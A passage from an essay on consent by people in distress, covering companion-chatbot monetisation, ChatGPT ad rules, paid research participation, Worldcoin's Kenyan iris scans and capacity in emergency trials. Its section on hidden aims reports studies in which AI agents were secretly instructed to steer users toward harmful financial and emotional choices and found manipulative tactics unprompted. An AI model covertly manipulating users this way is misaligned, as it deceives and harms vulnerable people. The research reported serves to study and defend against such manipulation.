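A longer conversation also gives a company more chances to sell something. In January 2025 three advocacy groups, the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project, complained about Replika to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. Chow (2025) reports in *AI Companion App Replika Faces FTC Complaint* that the groups allege Replika's chatbots send blurred "romantic" images that lead to an offer of the paid version when clicked, and suggest upgrading during especially emotional or sexually charged parts of a conversation.

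Tech Justice Law Project's *TJLP, Young People's Alliance, and Encode File FTC Complaint* summarises the complaint's other allegations, which concern how Replika attracts users. Its advertisements allegedly promise vulnerable people therapeutic benefits that no clinical evidence supports, and use testimonials from people who do not exist. Encode describes the app as "engineered to exploit users for their time, money, and personal data".

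These are all still allegations. Replika did not answer requests for comment from TIME, which first reported the story, and no ruling on the complaint is publicly known. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies with companion chatbots to explain, among other things, how they make money from users' engagement, but Replika's maker, Luka, was not one of them. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that this type of inquiry is not a law enforcement investigation, though it can influence later enforcement.

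Andrew Ferguson, who had just become head of the FTC when the groups complained, had already objected to this sort of regulation. In a 2024 statement about targeted advertising, which Chow quotes, he wrote that regulators should "avoid creating categories of permitted and prohibited emotional responses". He has a point, because a charity's appeal or a film trailer may also try to make people cry. But the most serious allegation against Replika is about timing. A regulator could ban companies from using a customer's distress to time a sale without deciding which feelings advertisements may arouse.

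The same issue arose with general-purpose chatbots in 2026. On 16 January OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024 (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *OpenAI's New Business Model*, 2026). On 22 January US Senator Edward Markey warned Altman that advertisements could "play upon" users' "emotional connection with the chatbot" (Markey, 2026). He also wrote to the heads of six other technology companies (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

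Many people who could see such advertisements are in distress. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which almost half of the severely distressed adults who use generative AI turned to it for help.

When OpenAI began testing advertisements, it promised that they would not appear near topics such as health, mental health or politics. By August it was accepting some advertisements for health and financial products and had changed its rules four times since March, according to Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. The rules on what advertisers may sell are separate from those on where advertisements may appear, and the placement rules are now fairly detailed. The 20 November version of OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026) bars advertisements from conversations that show a real person's grief, loneliness, relationship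 distress, serious financial hardship or unhealthy emotional dependence on ChatGPT.

This is an unusually clear case of a company recognising situational vulnerability. The list describes circumstances, not groups, so it would include the newly widowed accountant today but might not next spring. But the protection applies to each conversation separately, and a passing reference to a hardship doesn't necessarily trigger it. If she tells ChatGPT about her husband's death and an hour later opens a new chat to ask about flights for his brother, it is unclear from the policy whether an advertisement may appear in the second chat. The policy also covers only advertisers' messages, and would not stop a companion app from asking her to subscribe.

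Software must detect that a man who has just lost his job is in trouble before it can keep loan advertisements away from him. A less scrupulous company could use the same detector to send him those advertisements. Users cannot easily check how a company uses the detector. OpenAI relies mostly on automated review, concedes that no review system is perfect, and says it monitors for mistakes.

The case for allowing the advertisements is that they pay for a service many people could not otherwise afford, and that a distressed person may want to hear about a nearby clinic. But she can ask about clinics without the advertisements, and answering her question is different from showing her an offer that a company has paid for.

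### Hidden aims, and whether a warning helps

Unlike a labelled advertisement, a chatbot that gives advice can favour its owner's product without any sign of it. In a 2025 study, Sahand Sabour and colleagues randomly assigned 233 people to a neutral AI agent, an agent with a hidden aim, or an agent with a hidden aim and a set of psychological tactics to use. In financial decisions, about 62% of people with the agent that had only a hidden aim shifted toward the harmful option, compared with 36% of those with the neutral agent. In emotional decisions, such as how to deal with a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%.

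Supplying the tactics made little difference, so the agents evidently found effective ones without being given them. A company that wanted more people to consent would not have to write a manipulative script, and an auditor who checked its instructions might find only a sales target. More than a third of the neutral agent's users also moved toward the worse financial option, so some of those who chose badly after talking to the other agents would have done so anyway.

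Karpas (2026) reports in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* that most recent US state bills on chatbot safety rely on telling people that they are talking to a machine. Michal Luria, a researcher at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Karpas that this misses the point, because nearly all users already know and knowing doesn't change how they respond. The participants who were polite to Jessie, for example, knew that they were talking to a machine.

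A warning about an AI's aim seems to work much better. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) had 488 people ask an AI agent for advice on a topic they had chosen. The agent had secret instructions to push them toward a harmful view, for example toward risky decisions if they asked about managing money. After the agent's third reply, about half of the participants saw a notice that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, they could open any suspect reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, the tactic named and the hidden aim explained.

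On a scale of 0 to 100, people without warnings moved 15.3 points toward the belief that the agent was promoting. People with warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. The test suggested for CelestAI's conversation with David was whether an asker could reveal why it chose its words and still expect to succeed. In this experiment, the warnings revealed why the agent chose its words, and it lost most of its influence.

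But the warnings were accurate only because the researchers controlled the manipulative agent. Before each reply, it recorded the tactic and aim it was about to use, and the warning system read that record, which a company with something to hide would not supply. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human judges agreed only moderately, and an AI classifier hardly agreed with them. To protect a person in distress, a warning system would need to identify tactics reliably from the text alone, or the law would have to make companies disclose their systems' aims.

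The warnings also greatly lowered people's ratings of the agent's ethics and good intentions, but had a smaller effect on whether they intended to follow its advice. People who received warnings carried on without resisting in 40% of their messages and challenged the agent's motives in fewer than 5%. Smith and colleagues worry that an interface like theirs could reassure people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system. For someone exhausted or frightened, it would probably be better to end the conversation than to explain each trick as it happens.

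In all of these experiments, the researchers decided when the conversation took place. Until recently, most chatbots had to wait for the user to write first, but personal agents can now start a conversation, and some can read a user's email and calendar. An agent with that access could have information about a redundancy or a hospital appointment before the user tells anyone. The invented example of the man whose girlfriend leaves him showed how much this could matter. An agent that can write first needs rules about when it may ask for something as well as what it may say.

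Most of the requests in this evidence were also small. The companion apps pressed users to stay a few more minutes, Replika allegedly pushed them to buy a subscription, and the agents with hidden aims tried to change people's minds about a purchase, a quarrel or a belief. A person can close the app, cancel the subscription or think again. Information is harder to take back, because a company may later sell or reuse what someone told its chatbot. But nobody in these studies agreed to anything like permanently erasing a dead husband's voice.

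A trick that gains eighty seconds of someone's time won't necessarily gain their consent to something irreversible. People usually think harder when more is at stake, and some would stop to ask a relative. But a request for something permanent has to succeed only once. Most of the people who answered Jessie's hook left within a couple of minutes and had probably lost nothing that mattered. If they had pressed "I agree" during those minutes, leaving afterwards would not have helped.

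### An asker with nothing to gain

Patients consent to irreversible surgery every day. In the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, Jemima Allen, Brian Earp, Julian Koplin and Dominic Wilkinson discuss Consent-GPT, a hypothetical conversational AI that would explain the procedure and answer the patient's questions. Surgeons now routinely delegate much of the consent process to other members of the team, such as junior doctors, who often have too little time and may not know the operation well. Allen and colleagues conclude that, at least in some clinical situations, the benefits of using an AI could far outweigh those of current practice.

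The proposal is strong because it compares the AI with a hurried junior doctor rather than with an ideal surgeon. A man who is about to lose part of his bowel could ask the system at eleven at night, for the fourth time, what living with a stoma bag is like, and get the answer in his first language without feeling that he is keeping anyone from other patients. CelestAI's unlimited patience was dangerous because it was used to get consent, but the same patience would help this man if the system used it only to answer his questions.

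Accuracy is the most obvious worry, since language models sometimes state false things fluently. Hannah Decker and colleagues found in 2023 that a chatbot's written descriptions of the risks, benefits and alternatives of common operations were easier to read than surgeons' descriptions and, on the whole, more complete and accurate. A live conversation is harder, because the patient may ask about his own case. Software that always omits one complication would also misinform everyone who has that operation at every hospital that uses it, while a junior doctor with the same habit misinforms only the patients on one ward. But the software leaves a transcript, so somebody can find the omission and correct it, which rarely happens with a bedside conversation.

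Patients may also trust such a system too little or too much. In one survey, 95.6% of respondents judged consent valid when a junior doctor took it, compared with 80.6% when the AI did. The gap matters because a patient who doubts that his consent counted may feel wronged even if nothing goes badly. But neither figure shows whether the consent is valid. People could easily approve of a junior doctor who explained almost nothing, and a survey about an imagined case doesn't measure what any patient understood.

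Too much trust may be the greater danger for someone in distress. If people are courteous to a chatbot that has just pretended to grab them, some patients will agree with one that seems kind and never tires, to avoid disappointing it. A patient may also want to avoid disappointing a junior doctor, but she can see that he is crying or that he looks at his wife before each answer, while a text system would receive only what he types.

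People have spent years agreeing to terms and conditions they have not read, and a patient with a consent assistant on his phone may treat it as one more screen to click through before the operation. The result could be worse than a rushed talk with a doctor, because the hospital would have a perfect record of a conversation the patient had ignored. The conversational format might partly counter this habit. When Ziang Xiao and colleagues compared a chatbot with an ordinary online consent form for research in 2023, the chatbot improved people's reading of the form and their sense of control. A consent assistant could go further and record a yes only after the patient had explained in his own words what the surgeon would remove and what could go wrong.

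Even if it solved all these problems, the assistant would be neutral only if the people running it were. Hospitals lose money when a patient withdraws and an operating theatre stands empty, and researchers need volunteers. If a manager judged the assistant by how many patients completed the form, and its developers adjusted it accordingly, it would gradually learn to get patients to complete the form. The experiment by Sabour and colleagues suggests that it would not need instructions on how to do this.

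Developers with good intentions can still make agreement the target, because uptake is a natural thing to measure. In a trial published in 2024, Kimberly Kaphingst and colleagues offered more than 3,000 patients genetic services for inherited cancer risk, through either a scripted chatbot or standard care, and found equivalent rates of uptake. Uptake was a sensible outcome to measure there, because the patients qualified for a service that many people never get. But the rate of agreement is the wrong target for a system that takes consent to an irreversible operation. Better measures would be how much patients understood a day later, how many regretted their decision after a year, and whether those who said no felt free to do so.

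No explanation is free of influence. "Ninety in a hundred survive" and "ten in a hundred die" give the same information, but people react to them differently. A neutral consent assistant can give both versions and should have no reason to prefer the one that gets more agreement. It can also treat a no as final unless the patient reopens the question, and call in a person when it detects distress. The surgeon or another clinician should still see the patient before the operation and ask whether he wants to go ahead.

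The accountant could use a system like this on the morning of her husband's death. If it were run by someone with no stake in her answer, it would first tell her that the recordings would be gone for good, and would probably suggest that she wait until her sister arrived. The company's own chatbot could give her the same information just as gently, but the company gets her messages and its permanent likeness only if she agrees, so it has a reason to ask before her sister arrives.

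## Payment for clinical trials and for iris scans

A company that wants the widow's recordings could offer her money for them. Researchers often pay people to join trials, and bioethicists have argued for decades about how much is too much. The usual fear is that a large sum amounts to undue inducement, so many of the US review boards that must approve research keep payments low.

### Whether a safe study can pay too much

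The bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel thinks this fear is almost always mistaken. In *Ending Concerns about Undue Inducement* (2004), he argues that an inducement is undue only if it leads people to accept a substantial risk of serious harm, and that ethical review excludes studies that carry such a risk. A study that meets the ethical requirements therefore cannot unduly induce anyone, however much it pays. He argues that people who complain of undue inducement are usually worried about some other feature of the study.

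In *Paying Research Participants*, Emily Largent and Holly Fernandez Lynch explain that a US review board must decide that a study's risks are reasonable without counting the payment as a benefit. They imagine a neighbour, Cate, who would rather stay indoors after a blizzard. If it would be reasonable for her to shovel your driveway for nothing, it doesn't become unreasonable when you offer her $1,000. But if she has a heart condition and shovelling could kill her, a large offer might tempt her to do something that was already unreasonable. Largent and Lynch also reject the common claim that high pay is coercive, because an offer of money is not a threat.

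But they think Emanuel goes slightly too far. A board assesses a study for the kind of people it will recruit and can't know each of them. If a procedure sometimes leaves people with numb fingers, most volunteers could live with that, but a concert pianist could lose his livelihood, and no board would think to exclude pianists. High pay might also tempt a Jehovah's Witness to join a study that involves a blood transfusion, or a woman to hide a past cancer from researchers whose treatment could greatly raise her risk of another.

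Other critics argue that payment can be wrong for reasons other than harm. Ruth Macklin, who wrote about paying research subjects as early as 1981, and Grant and Sugarman (2004), in *Ethics in Human Subjects Research*, hold that an offer can overcome a person's considered objections. Grant and Sugarman accept incentives in general but object when the person depends on the researcher, when the study is degrading or especially risky, or when the person's aversion is so strong, or so much a matter of principle, that only a large sum will overcome it. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* takes a similar view and argues that the wrong lies in making participation less voluntary. On this account, an offer is undue if someone who does not want to take part cannot resist it, even if the study is safe.

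The two sides are partly talking about different things. If undue inducement always involves serious harm, Emanuel is nearly right about well-reviewed research, and Largent and Lynch have found the exceptions. The critics are describing a person who may be thinking clearly but gives up something she believes in. That can be a real loss, though it is hard to say when it makes her choice unfree. Largent and Lynch point out that people become soldiers and firefighters partly for the pay, and few would call those choices involuntary. An outsider would find it difficult to tell whether a Witness who takes the money has betrayed his faith or decided that his daughter's school fees matter more.

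Paying volunteers too little can also be wrong. Largent and Lynch argue that cautious boards protect a few unusual volunteers at the expense of the majority, who were never at real risk of undue influence. If a board cuts a payment from $500 to $50, everyone who would have joined anyway loses $450. They want boards to start asking whether payments are high enough. *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives* replies that fairness may require reimbursing people's expenses and compensating them for their time, but does not require extra money meant only to change their minds. The distinction is sound in principle, but a volunteer who receives a single cheque for $500 can't easily tell how much of it is compensation and how much is incentive.

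### Two trials of payment

Until recently this debate had little evidence from real recruitment. Halpern, Volpp and colleagues (2021), in *Effectiveness and ethics of incentives for research participation*, tested payment inside two trials already recruiting. One trial compared ways of helping people with major depression stop smoking. The other tested whether turning exercise into a game would get hospital patients out of bed and walking. The researchers offered each eligible person nothing, a smaller sum or a larger one, chosen at random, and counted how many agreed to join.

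| Parent trial | No payment | Smaller payment | Larger payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping smoking | 47 of 216 (22%) | $200: 78 of 217 (36%) | $500: 104 of 221 (47%) |
| Walking in hospital | 98 of 216 (45%) | $100: 102 of 212 (48%) | $300: 92 of 214 (43%) |

The larger payment more than doubled enrolment in the smoking trial, but payment made no significant difference in the walking trial. Scott Halpern told The Hospitalist (2021) that the walking trial carried less risk and people were already more willing to join it, so money could probably change fewer people's decisions. Afterwards the researchers told the participants about the experiment and paid all of them the highest amount for their trial.

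To test for undue inducement, the researchers asked people to rate the risk of the parent trial on a ten-point scale. Normally, the more risk people see in a study, the less willing they are to join. If money makes people disregard danger, this link should weaken as the payment rises. The researchers measured the change as a ratio of odds, where 1 means that payment left the link unchanged and a higher ratio means that payment weakened it. They decided in advance to rule out undue inducement if the whole confidence interval lay below 2. Its upper limit was 1.15 in the smoking trial and 0.99 in the walking trial, so this criterion was comfortably met in both.

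A similar test found no sign that money attracted poorer people more than richer ones. Payment also had no significant effect on how long people spent reading about the risks, how risky they thought the trial was, how well they understood it, or whether they felt coerced.

In *Evidence for the Ethics of Incentivizing Clinical Trial Enrollment?*, Ngo, Kim and Chiong (2021) welcomed the data but objected to the test for undue inducement, first because of its definition of the term. Some bioethicists think an inducement is undue when it distorts how much risk people perceive, whereas Halpern and colleagues tested whether it changes how much the perceived risk matters to them.

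Their other complaint is about the threshold of 2. How much a payment may weaken the effect of perceived risk on enrolment is an ethical question, and the researchers had no evidence to guide their choice. Suppose that without payment, 40% of people who see little risk enrol, compared with 25% of those who see a lot, and that with payment, 40% of both groups enrol. Without payment, the odds of enrolling are two to three in the first group and one to three in the second, so seeing a lot of risk halves the odds. With payment, perceived risk makes no difference, so the ratio is 2 and the payment counts as undue. If the 25% were 26%, the ratio would be about 1.9 and the payment would pass the test.

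The complaint about the threshold is right in principle but makes little difference here, since any threshold above 1.15 would have given the same answer. Payment also didn't change how risky people thought the trials were, which partly answers the complaint about the definition. Neither result addresses the objection that Macklin, Grant and Sugarman raise. About 25 more people in every hundred joined the smoking trial at $500 than at no payment. A test based on perceived risk cannot show whether the money only compensated them for the bother of taking part or also overcame some people's considered objections, such as not wanting strangers to study their depression.

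Both parent trials were also low-risk, as Halpern and colleagues acknowledge, and neither involved anything like the permanent loss of the widow's recordings. The smokers had major depression, so the result is more relevant to people in distress than a study of healthy students would be, but a long illness is different from the first morning after a death. The trials are good evidence that moderate payments do not make people careless about modest risks, but they can't show how a large payment affects someone considering a grave and permanent risk.

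### Tokens for iris scans in Kenya

World, formerly called Worldcoin, has made an offer of this general kind to hundreds of thousands of people at once, in return for scans of their irises, which nobody can change. The project, which Alex Blania and OpenAI's Sam Altman co-founded in 2019, scans irises with a device called the Orb to give each person a digital proof that they are human. Kagonye (2026) reports in *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* that in 2023 the project offered Kenyans 25 of its own crypto tokens, worth about 8,200 shillings, for scans of their irises and faces. Other estimates of the tokens' value range from about $50 to $60.

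*Kenya High Court’s Worldcoin Determination*, a commentary from CIPIT, a Kenyan university research centre, reports that more than 350,000 people registered within a week of Worldcoin's launch in Kenya. Human operators, not an AI, asked people to take part. They ran the iris-scanning Orbs in shopping malls and other public places, and crowds queued at a conference centre in Nairobi. The government suspended the project in early August 2023. JURIST's *Kenya High Court halts Worldcoin data processing amid privacy concerns* (2023) quotes the data protection regulator's view that the payment "borders on inducement".

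In *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), five civil society organisations took the company behind World to the High Court of Kenya. Justice Roselyne Aburili ruled largely in their favour on 5 May 2025, holding that the consent was neither free, specific nor informed. Disclosures were vague, a single agreement covered several uses of the data, and operators often installed the app and accepted the terms on the user's behalf. She wrote that the tokens could be "an irresistible incentive, especially for vulnerable people", and that the project was using them for "luring desperate and poor Kenyans".

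The company said that people took part voluntarily and with informed consent, and that nobody had exchanged ordinary currency for data. Its local marketing partner added that users could withdraw their consent and have their data deleted. The currency argument is weak because people could trade the tokens. The company has since made a similar argument about Brazil. According to Biometric Update, it says there is "absolutely no exchange of money or tokens" when a person verifies their identity there.

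Aburili's reasoning about payment is less convincing than the rest of her judgment. She concluded that people had not consented freely because they might have felt they had to agree to get the reward. The same is true of every paid exchange, including the smoking trial, and in her reasons on consent she cites no evidence from the people who queued. Her finding about the operators is much stronger, because a man whose operator taps "accept" before he has seen the terms has not agreed to them, whether or not anyone pays him.

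She ordered the company to destroy the Kenyan data within seven days under the regulator's supervision. She also barred it from collecting more without an adequate risk assessment or with consent obtained through cryptocurrency. As the order is worded, the company could not offer tokens again even if it completed a satisfactory risk assessment. Emanuel would conclude the opposite about research, because he thinks a proper review removes the objection to payment.

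The deletion took much longer than a week. By November 2025 Kenyan officials had travelled to Germany, where the company had stored the scans, to watch it, according to Nation's *Worldcoin*. Capital Business' *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data* (2026) reports that the regulator publicly confirmed the deletion in a notice dated 20 January 2026, more than eight months after the judgment. World's operations in Kenya were still suspended when Nation published its account.

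Brazil's regulator has also stopped Tools for Humanity from offering tokens for iris scans. It reasoned that payment may interfere with free choice, especially when "potential vulnerability and insufficiency" give the money more weight (Biometric Update). It upheld the suspension in August 2025 (MLex, 2025, *Brazil's ANPD upholds suspension of iris-scanning project by Tools for Humanity*). The company's project, World, has continued to grow elsewhere. In July 2026 its foundation raised $52 million to expand its digital identity on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). By October World was offering proof-of-human checks for banks and AI agents (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*).

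### Nobody reviews the chatbot's offer first

Emanuel's argument depends on a reviewer who rejects dangerous studies before anyone offers a volunteer money, so it doesn't apply to the company in the widow's example. If its chatbot offered her $500 to erase her husband's voice, no independent person would have considered beforehand whether a woman in her position could reasonably agree. The same objection applies to using the Halpern trials as evidence about AI. They tested payment only in the kind of study that passes review, but a company's software can make offers that no review board would have approved.

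Kenyan law does have something resembling prior review. A company must assess the likely effects on people before it processes their data in ways that pose a high risk to their rights. But the company writes this assessment itself, and the assessment offers little protection if the company can start before anyone accepts it. Tools for Humanity submitted one in June 2022, after it had begun collecting data, and the regulator found it inadequate. The regulator told the company to restrict its processing for 60 days or until it could show a lawful basis. On 14 September the company's lawyers replied that it would go ahead, and the regulator's certificate registering the company's German arm is dated the next day. The mass sign-ups took place the following summer.

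An independent body should have to approve any offer that asks for something permanent before the first person receives it. That body could not use the research standard unchanged. A research review board can ignore payment because the knowledge a study produces may justify its risks, but most ordinary bargains would fail that test. People reasonably give up a house or work in a mine for money, though it would be foolish to do either for nothing.

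Under a better test for offers to people in distress, the reviewer would take the payment into account and ask whether someone with the same stake in the matter, but past the worst of the distress, would find the deal reasonable. A widow two years after the death might well sell a company a copy of the recordings. She would be much less likely to let it erase the originals, particularly since the company doesn't need to erase them to make a likeness.

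A trial offers the same payment to everyone in a group, so a review board can read the offer in advance. An AI may write a different offer for each person and revise it after each refusal. The reviewer would therefore have to approve limits instead of a script, such as the most the AI may offer, the permissions it may never request and the people it may not approach. Someone would also have to check the conversations afterwards. The reviewer's assumptions would still not fit some people, such as the pianist. A company might reasonably treat a voicemail about groceries as trivial, without knowing that it is the only recording in which the husband says his daughter's name.

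Reviewing every offer a chatbot makes would be far too expensive, and it would stop people from getting things they want. A discount on running shoes doesn't need review, because the buyer can return them. The case for review is strongest when no court could undo the act afterwards. The Kenyan court could at least order the company to destroy the data.

### Comfort in place of money

The chatbot originally offered the widow a likeness of her husband, not money. The idea of undue inducement is not limited to money, so a promise of relief from grief or loneliness could also distort a person's judgment. Review boards, however, may count a chance of getting better as a benefit of a study but may not count payment, and a company will naturally describe comfort as a benefit.

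A reviewer should treat the likeness as payment for erasing the recordings, because the erasure itself would give the widow no comfort. The company has attached the likeness to it, much as a researcher attaches $500 to a study. CelestAI's offer is more like surgery, where the patient's relief comes from the operation itself, because the life it promises is the direct result of uploading. The offer may still be unfair, but not because it bundles an unrelated reward with a permanent act.

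Comfort may be a stronger inducement than money in some ways. Almost everyone can use $500, while this likeness would mean almost nothing to a stranger but could mean a great deal to her. Ngo and colleagues doubt that the sums in the Halpern trials were undue, but suggest that incentives aimed specifically at the vulnerabilities of underserved people could be. An offer of a dead husband's voice is inherently aimed at a vulnerability. It is also harder to judge in advance, because she knows what $500 will buy but can't know whether the likeness will console her or upset her. She may also want it less in a year, when the recordings will still be gone.

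On the other hand, her wish for comfort is closer to her own values than a wish for money would be. The Jehovah's Witness gives up a principle for something unrelated to it, whereas the widow wants the likeness because she loves the man in the recordings. That is a good reason to want it, and a rule that treated her longing as a bribe would be insulting, but her love is also a reason to keep the recordings.

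Dependence makes the problem worse, as Grant and Sugarman's conditions suggest. Imagine a man who has talked to a companion app every night since his divorce. The company asks for permanent rights to everything he has told the app, and says the companion will stop replying unless he agrees. For Largent and Lynch, this would be coercion only if the company owed him those replies, and the company may answer that it owes him nothing beyond the month he has paid for. Even if that is true, the company would be using a dependence that its own product helped to create.

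An inducement may also affect which questions people ask. In *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, the economist Sandro Ambuehl paid people to eat insects, among other things. Those who stood to earn more looked more often for encouragement to do it. He argues that this can be a sensible way to search for information, and that it does not justify limits on payment. His conclusion is less reassuring when the party making the offer also supplies the information. If the widow asks whether the likeness will laugh as her husband did, the chatbot can answer truthfully without mentioning the recordings.

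Nobody seems to have repeated Halpern's test with comfort instead of money. Researchers could do it safely by offering bereaved volunteers different kinds of memorial in return for a permission they could later withdraw. They would first ask how much each person minded giving it. If those who minded most were still the least likely to agree, however appealing the memorial, that would be some evidence that comfort doesn't impair people's judgment. If that difference disappeared, that would be a good reason not to make such offers to recently bereaved people.

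## Consent during a heart attack or stroke

Most of the evidence on whether fear or shock takes away the capacity to decide comes from emergency medicine. Researchers who test treatments for heart attacks and strokes have to recruit people during the emergency, and some have gone back later to ask patients and families what it was like. The accountant isn't ill, but her position is close to that of a woman whom a doctor has just asked to enroll her husband in a trial.

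### A decision in under five minutes

A man with a major heart attack usually goes straight to a room where a cardiologist opens the blocked artery through a thin tube. If the hospital is running a trial comparing two blood thinners, somebody has to ask him to join before the procedure, when he is frightened, in pain and possibly on morphine. In the Swedish trial VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART, staff explained the study aloud, took spoken consent in front of a witness, and brought the written form afterwards. *Patients acceptance and comprehension to written and verbal consent (PAC–VC)* (Kashur, Ezekowitz and colleagues, 2023) describes a Canadian trial in which ambulance crews read patients a script on the way to hospital and a research nurse followed up with the form within 72 hours. American trials have mostly used the full consent form from the start.

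Strokes are just as urgent. Doctors can treat some of them by pulling the clot out of the artery, but the chance of a good outcome falls by about 6% with each hour of delay in the first six hours, according to van den Bos, van den Berg and colleagues (2021), in *Patient and proxies' attitudes towards deferred consent in randomised trials*. The patient may also be unable to speak or understand, so researchers often have to ask a relative to decide as the patient's surrogate.

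Dickert, Scicluna and colleagues (2019), in *Emergency Consent*, interviewed 176 people who had agreed to heart attack or stroke trials in the United States. All 92 heart attack respondents were patients, while 69 of the 84 stroke respondents were surrogates. Every row of the table after the first covers only the 75 stroke and 57 heart attack respondents who remembered the trial.

| Answer | Stroke | Heart attack |
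|---|---|---|
| Remembered the trial, after a reminder if necessary | 89% | 62% |
| Remembered signing a consent form | 87% | 75% |
| Remembered reading at least part of the form | 80% | 44% |
| Decided in under five minutes | 63% | 81% |
| Were glad that someone asked them first | 92% | 83% |
| Would have preferred the doctor to decide and ask later | 16% | 26% |

More than nine in ten people in each group said they had felt no pressure to join. But when the interviewers asked them to describe the study, only 18% of the stroke group and 6% of the heart attack group mentioned a comparison of treatments. About a third remembered hearing about risks.

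Dickert and colleagues summarise the last row as a preference for not being asked. But the statement people agreed with was narrower, because the doctor would still have come back to ask whether they wanted to stay in the study.

The surrogates are the most useful people here for judging the effect of distress, since they had neither brain damage nor sedation. Only 14% of the stroke group rated their stress at the time as 5 or less out of 10, compared with 42% of the heart attack patients. Yet the stroke group remembered more, read more of the form, and were twice as likely to recall asking questions. They often had longer to decide, and the interviewers reached them sooner afterwards, so distress wasn't the only difference between the groups. But if severe distress were enough to stop people taking in information, the more distressed group should have done worse.

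A person can still fail to take in what they are told. *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026) reports on questionnaires sent to survivors of cardiac arrest and to relatives, some of them bereaved, after a Dutch trial of a heart-lung machine for resuscitation. Seven of the 32 who replied had not been aware of the trial. One woman, whose husband had already died when she was told, wrote, "They did tell me, but it didn't really register." Her situation was close to the accountant's, and the people who told her were trying to help.

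### Recall, and the people nobody interviewed

Dickert's interviews took place on average about two years after a stroke and nearly three after a heart attack. *Patient experience of the informed consent process during acute myocardial infarction* (Olsson, Ring and colleagues, 2020) reports what 414 patients in the Swedish VALIDATE-SWEDEHEART trial told nurses about a week after joining. About 94% remembered the request, and 85% of those felt positive about it. Asked about timing, 68% wanted to be consulted before they were entered in the trial, 5% would have preferred to hear about it later, and 27% thought it made no difference. The gap between that 5% and the 26% in the American heart attack group may be partly due to wording, because the Swedish results count people who didn't mind separately.

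Few patients seem to have relied on written information. *Key stakeholder perceptions about consent to participate in acute illness research*, a systematic review by Gobat, Gal and colleagues (2015), gives figures from two heart attack trials. In one, 28% of participants and 7% of those who refused had read the information sheet; in the other, 19% and 8% had. Whatever the other participants understood came from a short conversation. Those who refused were even less likely to have read the sheet, which makes some sense, because a person can know they don't want to join an experiment that day without knowing what it involves.

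None of these figures measures capacity. A patient may fully understand an explanation and choose sensibly, then forget it because of a sedative, while another may remember the doctor's kind manner and signing the form without having understood it. Being glad to have been asked is separate from both understanding and memory. Dickert and colleagues still value asking, because it shows respect and gives people some control even when they understand little. That is a good reason to ask, but it doesn't make the patient's answer valid.

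The results could also have been different if everyone had answered. Only 36% of the people the hospitals referred to Dickert's team agreed to talk. The interviewers didn't ask about consent when heart attack patients didn't remember the trial, which left out 35 of the 92. Of the 57 who did remember it, 15 would have preferred the doctor to decide. The share among all 92 would be 16% if none of the other 35 had that preference, and 54% if all of them did.

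Both studies also left out everyone who had refused to join a trial. *Informed consent during the clinical emergency of acute myocardial infarction* (Williams, French and White, 2003), a study of 399 heart attack patients, included some people who had refused. Olsson and colleagues report that in this study, 61% of those who refused thought they had had too little time, compared with 25% of those who agreed. Interviewing only people who agreed will therefore make the way patients were asked look gentler than it was.

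The evidence shows that some people in acute distress can make decisions, but it is too weak to show that most of the people in these trials gave informed consent. Their poor understanding of the trials suggests that many did not.

### Testing capacity, and what a test can miss

An assessor has to test whether someone has capacity at the time. The usual instrument in research is the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Clinical Research (MacCAT-CR). *Assessing children's competence to consent in research by a standardized tool* cites a review of 23 instruments in which the MacCAT-CR and the version for treatment decisions, the MacCAT-T, had the most empirical support.

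The MacCAT-CR is a semi-structured interview built on the four abilities. The interviewer explains the study in stages and checks what the person has understood, then asks how the study bears on her situation, how she compares taking part with not taking part, and what she chooses. In the version used in one study of depression, a person could score up to 26 points for understanding, 8 for reasoning and 6 for appreciation. Capacity is a yes-or-no judgment, so a clinician still has to decide whether the scores are high enough for the decision at hand.

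Assessing a person's capacity to consent takes time. *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* warns that the tools are hard to use in busy clinics. They would be even harder to use in an ambulance. A chatbot could easily spend half an hour on the interview, but a company's chatbot would be assessing the widow's capacity when the company wanted her to be found capable.

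Researchers have often used these tools with depressed people, the best available comparison for someone whose mood has changed how she sees her choices. *Depression and decision-making capacity for treatment or research* (Hindmarch, Hotopf and Owen, 2013) reviewed the results. Most depressed people scored well, including many inpatients. In one study, 24% of 92 depressed inpatients were impaired in at least one of the three abilities tested, most often appreciation. In another, clinicians using the MacCAT-T to guide their judgment found that 31% of 67 depressed inpatients lacked capacity to decide about treatment. More severe depression made incapacity more likely.

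Milder symptoms seem to matter less. In *Psychosocial Predictors of Healthcare Decision-Making Capacity in Older Adults*, a study of cognitively healthy people, depressive symptoms were associated with lower decision-making capacity only among the few participants whose symptoms were clinically elevated, and anxiety did not predict capacity. Neither finding supports treating people as incapable because they are unhappy or worried, though ordinary anxiety is very different from distress in the first hours after a death.

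The philosopher Carl Elliott raised a harder objection in 1997. A severely depressed man may understand the risks of a trial, accept that they apply to him and reason about them coherently, yet not care whether he comes to harm. He could pass a test of the four abilities. Elliott thought such a man was not accountable for his decision, because it came from the illness and not from the person he was when well.

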